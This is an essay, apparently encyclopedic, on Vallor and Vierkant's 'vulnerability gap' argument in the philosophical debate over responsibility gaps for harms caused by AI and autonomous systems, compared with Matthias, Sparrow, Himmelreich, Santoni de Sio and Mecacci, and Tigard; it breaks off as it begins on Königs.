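# Tillmann Vierkant's place in the debate over AI responsibility gaps

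## The responsibility gap in Matthias and Sparrow

Tillmann Vierkant is a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who has also co-written work on free will and consciousness. He and his colleague Shannon Vallor have joined a debate about responsibility gaps, which arise when an AI system causes a harm that someone seems obliged to answer for, yet it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The debate goes back to 2004, when Andreas Matthias asked in *The responsibility gap* who answers for machines that learn. Since then, explanations of the gap have usually focused on missing knowledge and control. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue that these matter less than a "vulnerability gap": the people who run AI systems seldom have to face the people those systems harm.

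### Moral responsibility and legal liability

A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it would be appropriate to praise or blame them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes responsibility as a link between an agent, who acts, and a patient, whom the action affects. Holding an agent responsible can mean asking what they intended and believed. It can also mean responding with what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, which are emotions such as resentment, gratitude and guilt that people feel in response to how people treat one another.

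Most accounts agree on two conditions. The epistemic condition requires that the agent knew, or could have known, what they were doing. The control condition requires that the agent had enough control over what they did. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* has a simple case: a wheel comes off a moving car. If the driver drove responsibly and had the car checked regularly, and if nobody could have foreseen the fault, she is blameless for the damage. A driver who skipped the checks has no such excuse, because she could have known. (Philosophers often add that the agent must have acted freely, but coercion plays little part in arguments about AI.)

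Legal liability is narrower than moral responsibility because it settles only who must pay or take the penalty. Under strict liability, a firm may owe compensation for a harm that was not its fault, and nobody need think worse of it. Vallor and Vierkant think the law can close only part of the responsibility gap, though Matthias mostly runs moral and legal responsibility together, which can make a well-drafted statute seem enough. Vallor and Vierkant imagine an autonomous vehicle that drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam. A corporate fine, without blame for anyone in particular, would not satisfy the victims or restore public trust.

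### Matthias's learning machines

With ordinary machines, Matthias observes, people already have a workable rule. The operating manual sets out what the device will do in normal use, and in this way control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because exploding is no part of what candles do. The rule only works if someone can say in advance what the machine will do. For learning machines, he argues, nobody can:

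1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can, even in principle, predict everything it will do.
3. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. So for some of the harm that such machines cause, nobody is responsible.

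Matthias devotes most of his argument to the claim about prediction. A traditional expert system stores its knowledge as explicit rules, which an engineer can read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so the engineer can only run test cases and observe the results. Testing is less reliable still with reinforcement learning, because the system keeps changing as it improves by trial and error while in use. Its designer also cannot eliminate the errors, because the system needs to make them in order to learn.

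Matthias illustrates how these steps fit together with an adaptive elevator, which studies the traffic in an office tower and adjusts itself to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the meeting he misses costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer can point out that the elevator has altered its own parameters since it left the factory. An engineer might prove that the algorithm will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting times, but that would not rule out a long wait for one passenger on one day. Matthias argues that knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not settle who is responsible either, because it is no guarantee against a particular error. Much of the later criticism is aimed at this claim, since people often do hold each other responsible for running a known risk.

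Matthias barely argues that the machine cannot be responsible. He sets aside whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence because he thinks the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. Vallor and Vierkant supply the missing argument that an unconscious artefact does not meet even the most basic conditions of moral agency.

It is less clear why the result is a gap and not just an accident. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle down a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, society absorbs the loss, and he finds nothing troubling in this. Learning machines seem to trouble him because, as they take over more work, more harm falls outside the traditional rules, and at some point this offends people's sense of justice.

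Society can then give up such machines or live with the gap. Matthias thinks giving them up is unrealistic because planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complex for simple, verifiable programs. He also doubts that most citizens would accept leaving such tasks undone. So he calls for changes in moral practice and legislation, but does not say what they should be.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

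Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war, where having no one to blame is much harder to accept than when an elevator is late. In his example, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The weapon had reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome or that the attack would frighten others. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge.

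Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, a requirement that the philosopher Peter Königs has since disputed. In Sparrow's view, killing people when nobody can answer for the decision treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people behind them. Sparrow does not demand a culprit for every death, because accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to find one. This separates a responsibility gap from bad luck more clearly than anything in Matthias.

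Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are responsible. They are if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets. A system that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

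Sparrow reports that armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow thinks the same is true of weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not of weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer's orders influence what those weapons do without determining it. The more the machine controls the choice, the less fair it is to punish the officer. He also doesn't expect requiring human approval to help for long, because combat is getting too fast for it, the communication link is an obvious target, and an army that does without approval will have the advantage over one that insists on it.

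The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow argues that to call someone morally responsible is to say that they are a fitting target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. Punishing them must then at least make sense, even if it is impossible in practice, as when a killer escapes abroad. An army could lock up a robot or destroy it, but whether this would be punishment depends on what it does to the robot. Sparrow assumes that on the most plausible theories punishment has to make the offender suffer, because retribution requires suffering and deterrence seems to.

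The suffering must also be morally compelling in the way human suffering is, so that people could intelligibly feel sympathy for the machine, or remorse if its suffering turned out to be unnecessary. If a grieving relative asked whether the machine had suffered enough for what it did, nobody could decently reply that its gears are grinding for want of oil, or that it can no longer go online to play chess. Sparrow's test is whether people who had punished a robot for a bombing would feel, on learning that another aircraft dropped the bomb, that they had seriously wronged the robot and owed it recompense. A robot that passed would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. Sparrow doubts that any machine will pass, but his argument requires only the weaker claim that no weapon in prospect comes close.

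One can question whether punishment requires suffering and whether responsibility requires punishment. Sparrow concedes in a note that punishment aimed at reform may not require suffering. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, discusses a related proposal by Thomas Hellström that a learning robot could respond to praise and blame much as it responds to training, so blaming it might deter it. She argues that Hellström shows only that people will be inclined to treat robots as responsible, not that they would be justified in doing so. Responsibility may also not require punishment, since a person can owe an explanation or an apology without deserving to suffer. Philosophers call this answerability, and a machine's incapacity to suffer does not obviously settle whether some human is answerable for it.

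Sparrow argues that a machine can be too independent for its officer to be responsible for what it does, yet still not be responsible itself. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who decide and act for themselves, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. Yet child soldiers do not understand the full moral dimensions of what they do, and so cannot connect a punishment with their crime. A child assassin may be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but that does not make the child responsible. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will also act independently without being responsible for what they do. An army that uses them must then be unfair either to the victims, for whose deaths nobody is held responsible, or to the officer who takes the blame.

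Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers may weaken his argument more than it helps. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. They think Kony is clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is almost competent to do it, as when an adult hands a learner driver the keys and stays at home. Sparrow could reply that Kony is responsible for arming the children but not for each particular killing, though his critics can also use that distinction.

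### The reply that whoever deployed the machine is responsible

Vallor and Vierkant say the most obvious reply to Matthias is that even if nobody could have foreseen the bombing or the wait on the 34th floor, the machine's unpredictability was itself predictable, and whoever put it to work could have used something else. They credit this reply to Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson. In *Software Agents, Anticipatory Ethics, and Accountability* (2011), Johnson warned that merely thinking of such systems as autonomous is morally problematic, given the questions of responsibility and liability at stake. Her 2014 article added that accepting a machine nobody can control is a separate decision from accepting that nobody answers for it. Any responsibility gap would therefore result from people choosing an arrangement that allows it.

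Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, makes the reply more precise. He grants that responsibility requires control, which he defines strictly. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs when she gives the order and does not occur when she withholds it. Suppose she orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs surrendering soldiers after mistaking them for a legitimate target. She does not control whether the drone bombs these soldiers, since in a similar situation it might have bombed others, or nobody. She does control a broader outcome, in which the drone flies and bombs some targets or none. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and control over it is control over a risk. He compares her to a killer who operates a machine that picks one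 of two victims at random. The killer did not control which of them died, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The epistemic condition is not a serious obstacle either, because any commander knows that targeting mistakes happen.

The broader outcome is slightly odd. "Some targets or none" covers every possibility, so the commander really controls only whether the drone flies. That may be enough for the reply, since Himmelreich claims only that she can be answerable for taking the risk, which obliges her to explain herself and perhaps to apologise. Whether she is also blameworthy depends on her evidence and on whether she was reckless or negligent. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a harm can be and still count as part of the risk she took.

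The usual objection to a policy of not deploying such machines is that it gives up too many benefits. Vallor and Vierkant cite Daniel Tigard for the point that refusal makes less sense as the systems become more useful and, in aggregate, safer. Matthias had anticipated this objection. He allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without advertising their dangers, but added that there may be no safe alternative to sell. His lung-cancer example illustrates the point better. A program reads biopsy images in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist, and its designers have tuned it to avoid missing cancers, which produces more false alarms. Eventually a healthy patient gets a cancer diagnosis. Without the program, patients there might get no diagnosis at all, and no expert is available to check each result.

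A machine's usefulness weakens the case for blaming its deployer, but it does not cancel responsibility. If deploying the machine was the right decision, it is hard to say what the deployer did wrong. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with an anti-malarial drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. The company that sells it is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but if the drug is as reliable as morality requires, nobody is to blame. They extend the reasoning to robots that sometimes kill non-combatants by mistake, provided that the robots expose non-combatants to less risk than all-human armies do, and to as little as the technology allows. Some people with a right not to be attacked would still die without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller call this a blameworthiness gap, and they think a just war can tolerate it.

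So the reply does well on answerability but leaves a gap in blame. Even on answerability, it relies on a favourable case. Himmelreich assumes an idealised military hierarchy in which commanders at each level have domains of control that do not overlap, and he sets aside what changes when a complex organisation decides collectively. Vallor and Vierkant's definition of an autonomous system includes people as well as software and machines, and they note that many different organisations typically build and deploy one. Asking who deployed it may then produce a long list of people, each of whom made a small part of the decision.

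## The vulnerability gap: the argument step by step

Philosophers call the difficulty of finding a responsible person among so many contributors the problem of many hands, and Vallor and Vierkant think the responsibility gap comes mainly from it. The argument that this matters more than missing knowledge or control has five steps:

1. People too often lack knowledge of what they do and control over it, so these failings cannot be what is special about AI.
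2. Holding people responsible is still justified, because it makes them more responsible over time.
3. It has this effect only if they are exposed to the resentment, hurt and indignation of those they harm.
4. Machines are not exposed to these emotions, and the problem of many hands shields the people around the machines.
5. So a gap remains, even where missing knowledge and control are no obstacle.

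A vulnerability gap arises when there is no identifiable person whom the victim trusted to take care and who is exposed in turn to the victim's response. By contrast, a doctor who makes a serious mistake is exposed to hurt feelings and to the possible loss of her reputation, income and professional standing.

The argument grew out of a University of Edinburgh project on how to make autonomous systems answerable. Vallor and Vierkant were both part of the team behind *Responsible Agency Through Answerability* (Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, 2023), a five-page conference paper. The team's poster from the same year, *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability* (Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, 2023), already contains much of the first two steps. In it, the team argues that people often do not understand or control the causes of their behaviour, yet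 they routinely repair the damage by talking to those affected, even when they have no good explanation to give. The team also proposed a software "mediator" to connect members of the public with organisations and staff who could answer them.

On the poster, only the people a system affects are vulnerable. In *Find the Gap*, the people who run the system have to be vulnerable too, which makes the problem harder to solve. A mediator could pass on prompt and accurate answers without making an organisation's staff any more vulnerable.

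### Knowledge and control in people

The evidence for the first premise comes from psychology, partly through an earlier paper, *Free will without consciousness?* (Mudrik, Gur Arie et al., 2022), which Vierkant co-wrote with eleven others, including the philosopher Manuel Vargas. The paper examines whether unconscious influences on decisions threaten free will. Vallor and Vierkant quote its list of subliminal priming experiments, in which participants see a word or picture too briefly to notice it and then supposedly decide differently. For example, national flags moved votes towards the political centre, and words about helping others increased donations from socially minded participants.

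Vallor and Vierkant admit that the reproducibility of such findings is hotly contested. Mudrik and colleagues are more cautious. They use the studies as examples of what could threaten free will, and say explicitly that they are not offering them as evidence that anything does.

That caution looks wise for flags. In *Has the Effect of the American Flag on Political Attitudes Declined*, Carter, Pandey and colleagues (2020) pooled their own laboratories' experiments on whether seeing the American flag makes people more conservative. They had published two and left 33 unpublished. Across 9,656 participants, the early experiments showed a conservative shift, but the effect later fell to roughly zero. The flag may have lost some of its Republican associations during Barack Obama's presidency, though Carter and colleagues, who include Ran Hassin, the leader of the flag experiment on the list, accept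 that the original results may have been false positives. A large preregistered project called Many Labs also failed to reproduce the American effect, as *Definitely maybe*, a 2015 critique of Hassin's claims about the unconscious, points out.

None of this directly tests the experiment on the list, which used subliminal images of the Israeli flag. Most of the American experiments used visible flags, and the two subliminal ones had only 147 participants between them. But other priming research has also replicated poorly. In its best-known experiment, people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly afterwards. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), large preregistered studies failed to reproduce the effect, and researchers have largely abandoned the field. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas* also lists two failed preregistered replications of subliminal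 anchoring, in which a number people do not consciously see is supposed to influence their later estimates.

Vallor and Vierkant also mention hunger and fatigue, but the evidence for these examples is not much stronger. Mudrik and colleagues report that two projects, one across 23 laboratories and the other across 36, failed to confirm that exercising self-control uses up a limited supply of it. A famous study found that judges granted parole more often after a meal break, but that may be because prisoners with lawyers went first in each session.

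The premise is easier to defend without priming, because the evidence for ordinary bias is stronger. Mudrik and colleagues cite meta-analyses of real trials in which race and gender affected sentencing. People also tend to believe a statement more after hearing it repeatedly, and *The evasive truth* calls this effect robust, citing a meta-analysis. In the first experiment of *Headlines win elections* (2023), about 82% of 88 participants voted for the fictitious candidate whose name had appeared most often in the news items they saw. The bias also appeared among participants who said they had paid no attention to the news.

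People can also confabulate, which means giving a sincere but false account of their own reasons. Mudrik and colleagues describe experiments in which changing some feature of a choice changed what participants chose, but participants did not mention that feature when asked what had guided them. (Critics doubt that such questions reliably measure what people are aware of.) Someone who confabulates can answer a demand for reasons fluently and still be wrong about why they acted.

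Bias and confabulation support a modest version of the premise, in which people are responsible for much that they understand and control only imperfectly, but they do not show that people usually fail the epistemic and control conditions. *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, a 2019 defence of the traditional picture, argues that even a primed decision is conscious, so the person would probably notice and correct a serious distortion. Mudrik and colleagues, who think freedom comes in degrees, similarly conclude that people who can recognise and act on reasons are usually free to a significant degree despite their biases.

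It is also doubtful that people and AI systems raise the same problem. Mudrik and colleagues distinguish awareness of what one has decided from awareness of how different factors influenced the decision. In most of the studies they reviewed, participants lacked only the second kind. A biased judge may not know why she chose a ten-year prison sentence, but she knows that she is imposing one. The maker of Matthias's elevator does not know whom it will leave waiting, or when. So the psychology shows that people often do not know why they act, whereas Matthias worried that they do not know what their machines will do. The first premise needs support from outside psychology if it is to cover both problems.

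### Responsibility as a skill

If people understand themselves this poorly, it may seem unfair to hold them responsible at all. Vallor and Vierkant answer with what Vargas calls the agency cultivation view, on which holding people responsible is justified because it makes them more responsible agents over time. The view builds on Strawson, who in 1962 started from how people actually hold one another responsible, and the emotions involved, rather than from a trait that makes someone responsible. Vallor and Vierkant say responsible agency is like mountain biking, which takes continual practice, and unlike lactose intolerance, which a person has without practice.

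The philosopher Victoria McGeer explains why nobody can keep up this skill alone. It partly consists in understanding shared norms, which change as people negotiate them, so each person needs to see how others react. Vargas calls the social surroundings that sustain or weaken responsible agency a "moral ecology". A manager who favours some staff without realising it may never discover this by introspection, but a colleague's resentment can alert her, and she can then guard against her favouritism. Mudrik and colleagues support this step by arguing that learning about an unconscious influence can make people freer, because they can then take measures against it. The view requires only that people have some ability to improve.

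On Vallor and Vierkant's account, people can also be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it. They imagine borrowing a friend's car, parking it safely and watching a passing driver scrape it. The borrower did nothing wrong, but owes the friend an explanation and perhaps help with the police report. Meeting these obligations is part of becoming someone who can be trusted with other people's property. Similarly, people who run an AI system may owe its victims an apology, a remedy or a reform, even if they could not have prevented the harm.

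This makes the second premise partly an empirical claim. Vallor and Vierkant say that new responsibility practices for autonomous systems are justified only if, over time, they cultivate more responsible agency. But they support the view mainly with philosophical argument, and it would be useful to know how often resentment improves people and how often it just makes them defensive.

### Why exposure matters

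On this account, emotions provide the motivation to change. A victim's indignation can move someone to prevent a harm from happening again, even if they could not have foreseen it the first time. The victim also has obligations, such as listening to the person's answer and treating them with some respect. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that exchanging information is not enough, because someone who explains a harm without being open to the victim's reaction has little reason to change.

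Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, also starts from the idea that responsibility practices shape agents, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about machines. In her example, a man breaks his promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch a match. His friend's resentment is not the reason why breaking promises is wrong, but he may keep his next promise only to avoid the unpleasant experience of being resented. Nobody can observe his motives, and he may rationalise if asked about them. Gogoshin infers that these practices reflect and train behaviour, and that anyone who can reliably follow moral norms is therefore a morally responsible agent, including robots if they can do this.

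She concedes that robots cannot feel guilt or the sting of blame, so blaming them would create a "blame vacuum". But she thinks many people also cannot give victims what they want from blame, for example because of addiction or mental disorder. For both robots and these people, she proposes social institutions that would help victims and stand in for wrongdoers who cannot make amends.

Vallor and Vierkant reject this account because they think responsibility practices aim to develop agents who understand moral reasons, not just agents who behave well. A machine behaves morally only because its designers, users and regulators understood the reasons for that behaviour. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Per-Erik Milam, who notes that nobody would call an asteroid a responsible agent just because engineers can steer it away from Earth.

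This is convincing about present machines, but it does not remove Gogoshin's doubt about people. If people are as bad at reporting their reasons as the first premise implies, it is hard to tell whether a victim's anger has improved someone's grasp of morality or only trained them to avoid anger. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that the difference shows up in new situations, where understanding reasons can still guide a person after a trained habit no longer applies.

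They also weaken the third premise at the end of their paper. They allow that something else might replace moral emotions in making people comply with norms. Inspections or the threat of losing a licence might do this, for instance. They would still want people to address one another directly about the harm they do, because this builds trust and forms people's moral identity. That is plausible, but it is a different claim from the third premise. If other incentives can make people behave better, the vulnerability gap is the loss of a valuable relationship and need not mean more harm.

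### Machines and the people behind them

Sparrow argued that a robot cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer, and the fourth premise begins with a similar claim about machines and moral emotions. Vallor and Vierkant do not cite him, and neither side draws the comparison. Sparrow applies his test only to the machine. He excuses the programmers and officers, who can suffer, because they lack control. What is new in Vallor and Vierkant's view is that they extend the test to the humans. An engineer is capable of shame, but she may never feel any for a particular harm if the organisation around her keeps the victim from reaching her.

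The suffering also has a different purpose. Sparrow has punishment in mind, while Vallor and Vierkant want shame and guilt to teach people something. This makes their problem look easier to fix, because reorganising a company could bring its engineers face to face with the people they harm, whereas reorganising an army cannot make a robot suffer. War is an awkward case for their view, though, because an officer who orders ordinary artillery fire is also far from the people it hits, and the dead cannot resent anyone. On their view, the wider moral community can express indignation on a victim's behalf, but then it could presumably do the same to a software company.

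Vallor and Vierkant's main argument about the humans is a thought experiment in three versions. In each, a wrong diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled. In the simplest version, a clinician makes the diagnosis herself and cannot explain, even in hindsight, why she chose the wrong disease. She still has to answer for it, whether or not she is to blame. Her patient's sense of betrayal may make her more careful, or more inclined to check with a colleague. There is no gap in this case, even though she does not know her own reasoning, because her relationship with the patient is intact.

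Now suppose the patient uploads test results to an autonomous system, which makes the diagnosis. A medical professional checks a sample of the system's results from time to time but never meets the patients. She works in a team with software engineers and data scientists, who are just as remote from the patients. The patient does not know whom to ask, and nobody on the team has a clear reason to think they are the one who should answer. There is a gap here, but the case introduces an AI system, removes the relationship and divides the work all at once, so it cannot show which change causes the gap.

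In the last version, there is still an AI system but no team. A medic invented, built and deployed the system alone, and she knows no better than anyone else why it made the mistake. Vallor and Vierkant think she must obviously answer to the patient. If so, the system's opacity did not create the gap, because the gap has gone even though the system is as opaque as before. This case also provides some of the support for the first premise that psychology could not.

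The example does less to rule out control as the explanation. The lone medic could have tested the system for longer, changed its design or not used it, while each member of the team could do only some of this. Himmelreich could say that the lone medic is answerable because she controlled the risk. When the team shrinks to one person, that person gains both exposure and control, so the comparison cannot show which closes the gap.

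Another of Vallor and Vierkant's examples separates exposure from control. An airline desk agent faces a stranded passenger and is fully exposed to his anger. Ten years ago she might have phoned the operations staff and argued on his behalf, but now she can do little more than point him to an app. They say it would be unfair to direct the anger at her, because she did not cause the problem and cannot fix it, and that she is wronged too, because her job leaves her unable to help. So exposure without control does not make someone a fair target for anger. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the control condition is a red herring, though the control that matters here is the power to put things right afterwards.

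### What AI adds to an old problem

Vallor and Vierkant admit that the vulnerability gap is "hardly unique" to AI, since corporations and bureaucracies have long shielded their staff from the people they affect. They think AI makes the gap worse through what they call agency disintegration, in which automation breaks up an act that used to have one author and one purpose. Someone using an image generator writes the prompt and chooses the final picture, but many of the artistic decisions in between belong to no one. Vallor and Vierkant say that artists who would be ashamed of copying from a colleague feel much less shame when the tool does the copying. They base this claim on online conversations, so it illustrates the idea more than it supports it.

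This step is in tension with the start of the argument, which denied that missing knowledge and control are what is special about AI because people lack them too. By the same reasoning, missing vulnerability isn't special to AI either, because companies also lack it. Vallor and Vierkant can reply that AI widens the vulnerability gap, but Matthias can say the same about the knowledge gap. A better reason to put vulnerability first is that the agency cultivation view can accommodate ignorance but not missing exposure. People can learn from others' reactions to harms they did not foresee, but only if those reactions reach them. This makes the argument depend much more on the third premise than on the first.

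Companies have the same problem, so a solution might already exist for them. In 2022 the philosopher Mandi Astola proposed treating collective responsibility as a virtue, so that groups would focus less on blame for the past and more on cultivating stable traits that make future wrongdoing less likely. Vallor and Vierkant reply that Astola's groups need a collective identity, which the many separate organisations behind an autonomous system usually lack. Even in a virtuous company, an employee might have no more power than the desk agent and be able to say only that everyone is very sorry and aims to do better. Vallor and Vierkant leave a fuller solution to future work.

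## Comparison with the four gaps and with those who deny a gap

Other philosophers had already proposed remedies for responsibility gaps or argued that none was needed. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts them into those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who accept that they exist but see little reason for concern, and those who are concerned. Vallor and Vierkant are clearly concerned, but the gap they describe is unusual, so arguments about the traditional gap may not apply to it.

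### Four gaps and one remedy

Matthias described only one of at least four problems, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish the gaps by the kind of responsibility that goes missing:

- A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong and nobody is to blame. Automated driving involves drivers, a manufacturer, software suppliers and several public agencies, and the software can be both opaque and unpredictable. After an avoidable crash, each of these people may have a good excuse.
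- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their reasons and actions to one another. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell a patient why an AI system reached its diagnosis. Besides opaque software, the causes include commercial secrecy, long chains of decisions and a lack of occasions for people to ask.
- A public accountability gap exists when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens. Case managers used to meet the people they decided about, but much of their discretion has passed to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies whose work the public rarely sees.
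- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use AI do too little to prevent harm, because they don't realise that this is their duty or because they lack the ability or motivation. One example is a manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that its effect on privacy is not her concern.

Because the causes differ, a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. More transparent software might help the doctor, but it would not let anyone foresee a particular car crash. Stricter liability rules might get the victims compensated, but a rich company can pay and carry on as before. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the expectation that such measures will be enough.

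Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticise Simpson and Müller, who would tolerate some blameless deaths if the risk were as low as the technology allows. They agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that this standard leaves engineers to decide what is feasible, and that engineers may honestly conclude that nobody is to blame when a well-informed outsider would disagree. Courts have faced a similar problem with medical negligence, and have tended to stop relying only on other doctors' opinions.

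The remedy they favour is meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Its two conditions apply to the whole system of people and machines. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can and cannot do. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role. The conditions do not require anyone to supervise the machine constantly. A self-driving car, for example, could meet them on a dedicated lane with signs it can read.

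Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply tracking to a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a pedestrian. The legal process focused on the operator inside, who could have intervened. But the car was there because Uber wanted to test features that were not yet safe and Arizona's authorities wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that it is fair, at least at first sight, to give Uber and the authorities some of the blame, and that both owe the victim's family and the public an explanation.

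### Where the vulnerability gap fits

Vallor and Vierkant do not discuss this classification, but their gap overlaps with two of the four. It resembles the moral accountability gap because the patient has nobody to question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that people who may have to explain themselves become more aware of their effect on others and more motivated to prevent harm, which is close to Vallor and Vierkant's claim about exposure. Their gap also resembles the active responsibility gap, since in both cases people may lack the motivation to do better.

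Still, the vulnerability gap does not always coincide with the moral accountability gap or the active responsibility gap. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to explain a diagnosis, which creates a moral accountability gap, but there is no vulnerability gap because her patient knows who she is and can be angry with her. If a remote team instead sent every patient a clear and accurate explanation of any mistake, the moral accountability gap would largely close, but the vulnerability gap would remain because nobody on the team would have to face a patient's reaction. A vulnerability gap also does not always produce an active responsibility gap, because a conscientious engineer may take every precaution without ever meeting a patient. It seems best to treat the vulnerability gap as a possible cause of missing motivation, and as a problem in its own right if Vallor and Vierkant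 are correct about the value of these encounters.

Tracing comes close to closing the gap. It requires someone who knows that others may hold her responsible, but it does not require that victims can find her, so she could accept her role completely and never hear from anyone. Vallor and Vierkant's argument suggests that victims must also be able to reach her, and their airline example suggests that she needs the power to put things right. Neither pair of authors proposes combining these conditions with tracing, but doing so would be a fairly small change to meaningful human control, and it is more specific than the remedy Vallor and Vierkant leave to future work.

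### Tigard's argument that there is no gap

Tigard's target in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) includes both the pessimists who want to scale back or halt AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as follows:

1. Either some human is responsible for what the machine did, or nobody is.
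2. If some human is responsible, there is no gap.
3. If nobody is responsible, there is no fitting target for blame, so the demand to hold someone responsible is mistaken, and again there is no gap.

The third step is persuasive about earthquakes but less so about arrangements that people have chosen. Suppose a hospital sets up its diagnostic system so that no member of staff has to answer to patients. An injured patient who demands an answer may have no fitting target, but she can reasonably complain that the hospital could have appointed someone and did not. Vallor and Vierkant seem to have something like this in mind when they insist that someone must have the duty to answer her.

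Vallor and Vierkant also describe Tigard's more positive case, which is that people already hold one another accountable for the unpredictable behaviour of animals, such as dogs that bite, and can demand that AI systems do better in future. Vallor and Vierkant agree with him that responsibility involves far more than knowledge and control, and that it is worth looking for creative ways to make AI systems more answerable, although machines cannot answer as moral agents.

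One such way is "technological answerability", which *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (Tigard 2021) defines as a device's capacity to recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it. Tigard offers it as a partial remedy for Danaher's worry that automation cuts the connection between what people do and what happens to them. In one example, an elderly woman asks her robotic assistant why the lights have gone down, and it tells her that she sleeps better when night-time conditions start at 19:00. In another, a music app discloses that a record label paid for its recommendation. Tigard claims only that this capacity might solve some problems while creating others, not that devices should have it, and he mostly leaves aside who deserves blame for the harm devices cause.

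Vallor and Vierkant object first that Tigard does not clearly justify the practices he relies on. People demand reasons from one another even though they often do not know their own, but it doesn't follow that they should. Tigard could reply that people hold others to account partly to help them learn from their mistakes, as he says in a passage Vallor and Vierkant quote. This is the agency cultivation view in outline, but he does not develop it or add their condition that new practices must actually have this effect.

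Their other objection is that Tigard treats answering as an exchange of information, and so neglects moral emotions and mutual vulnerability. This is unfair to his view of people. Tigard explicitly distinguishes answers from explanations. If someone asks a friend why he always chews with his mouth open, "because I need to breathe" is accurate, but it isn't what the questioner wants. Tigard counts excuses, apologies, simple acknowledgements and changes in behaviour as answers. He also begins with the reactive attitudes.

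The objection is much stronger against Tigard's view of machines. In both of his examples, the device only supplies information. He allows that devices might also adapt to what users want, but a device that apologised would have nothing to lose. He could answer that he designed the proposal for music and lighting, where nobody needs the device to feel ashamed, and not as a remedy for serious injury.

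The two sides also disagree about who should answer, although Vallor and Vierkant don't emphasize this. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh proposed that humans should answer on behalf of AI systems. Tigard thinks this loses the more meaningful exchange between the affected person and the device that affected them, so he wants the device itself to respond. Vallor and Vierkant would allow machines to give limited answers, but they focus mainly on humans, because only humans can become more responsible as a result. Tigard's approach makes sense for the lights, since few people want to contact an engineer about them, but a permanently disabled patient seems unlikely to prefer an answer from the software.

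### Königs's two challenges

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges those who worry about such gaps to say when they occur and why they matter, though he does not deny that they may exist. He defines a responsibility gap as a case where a system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system does.

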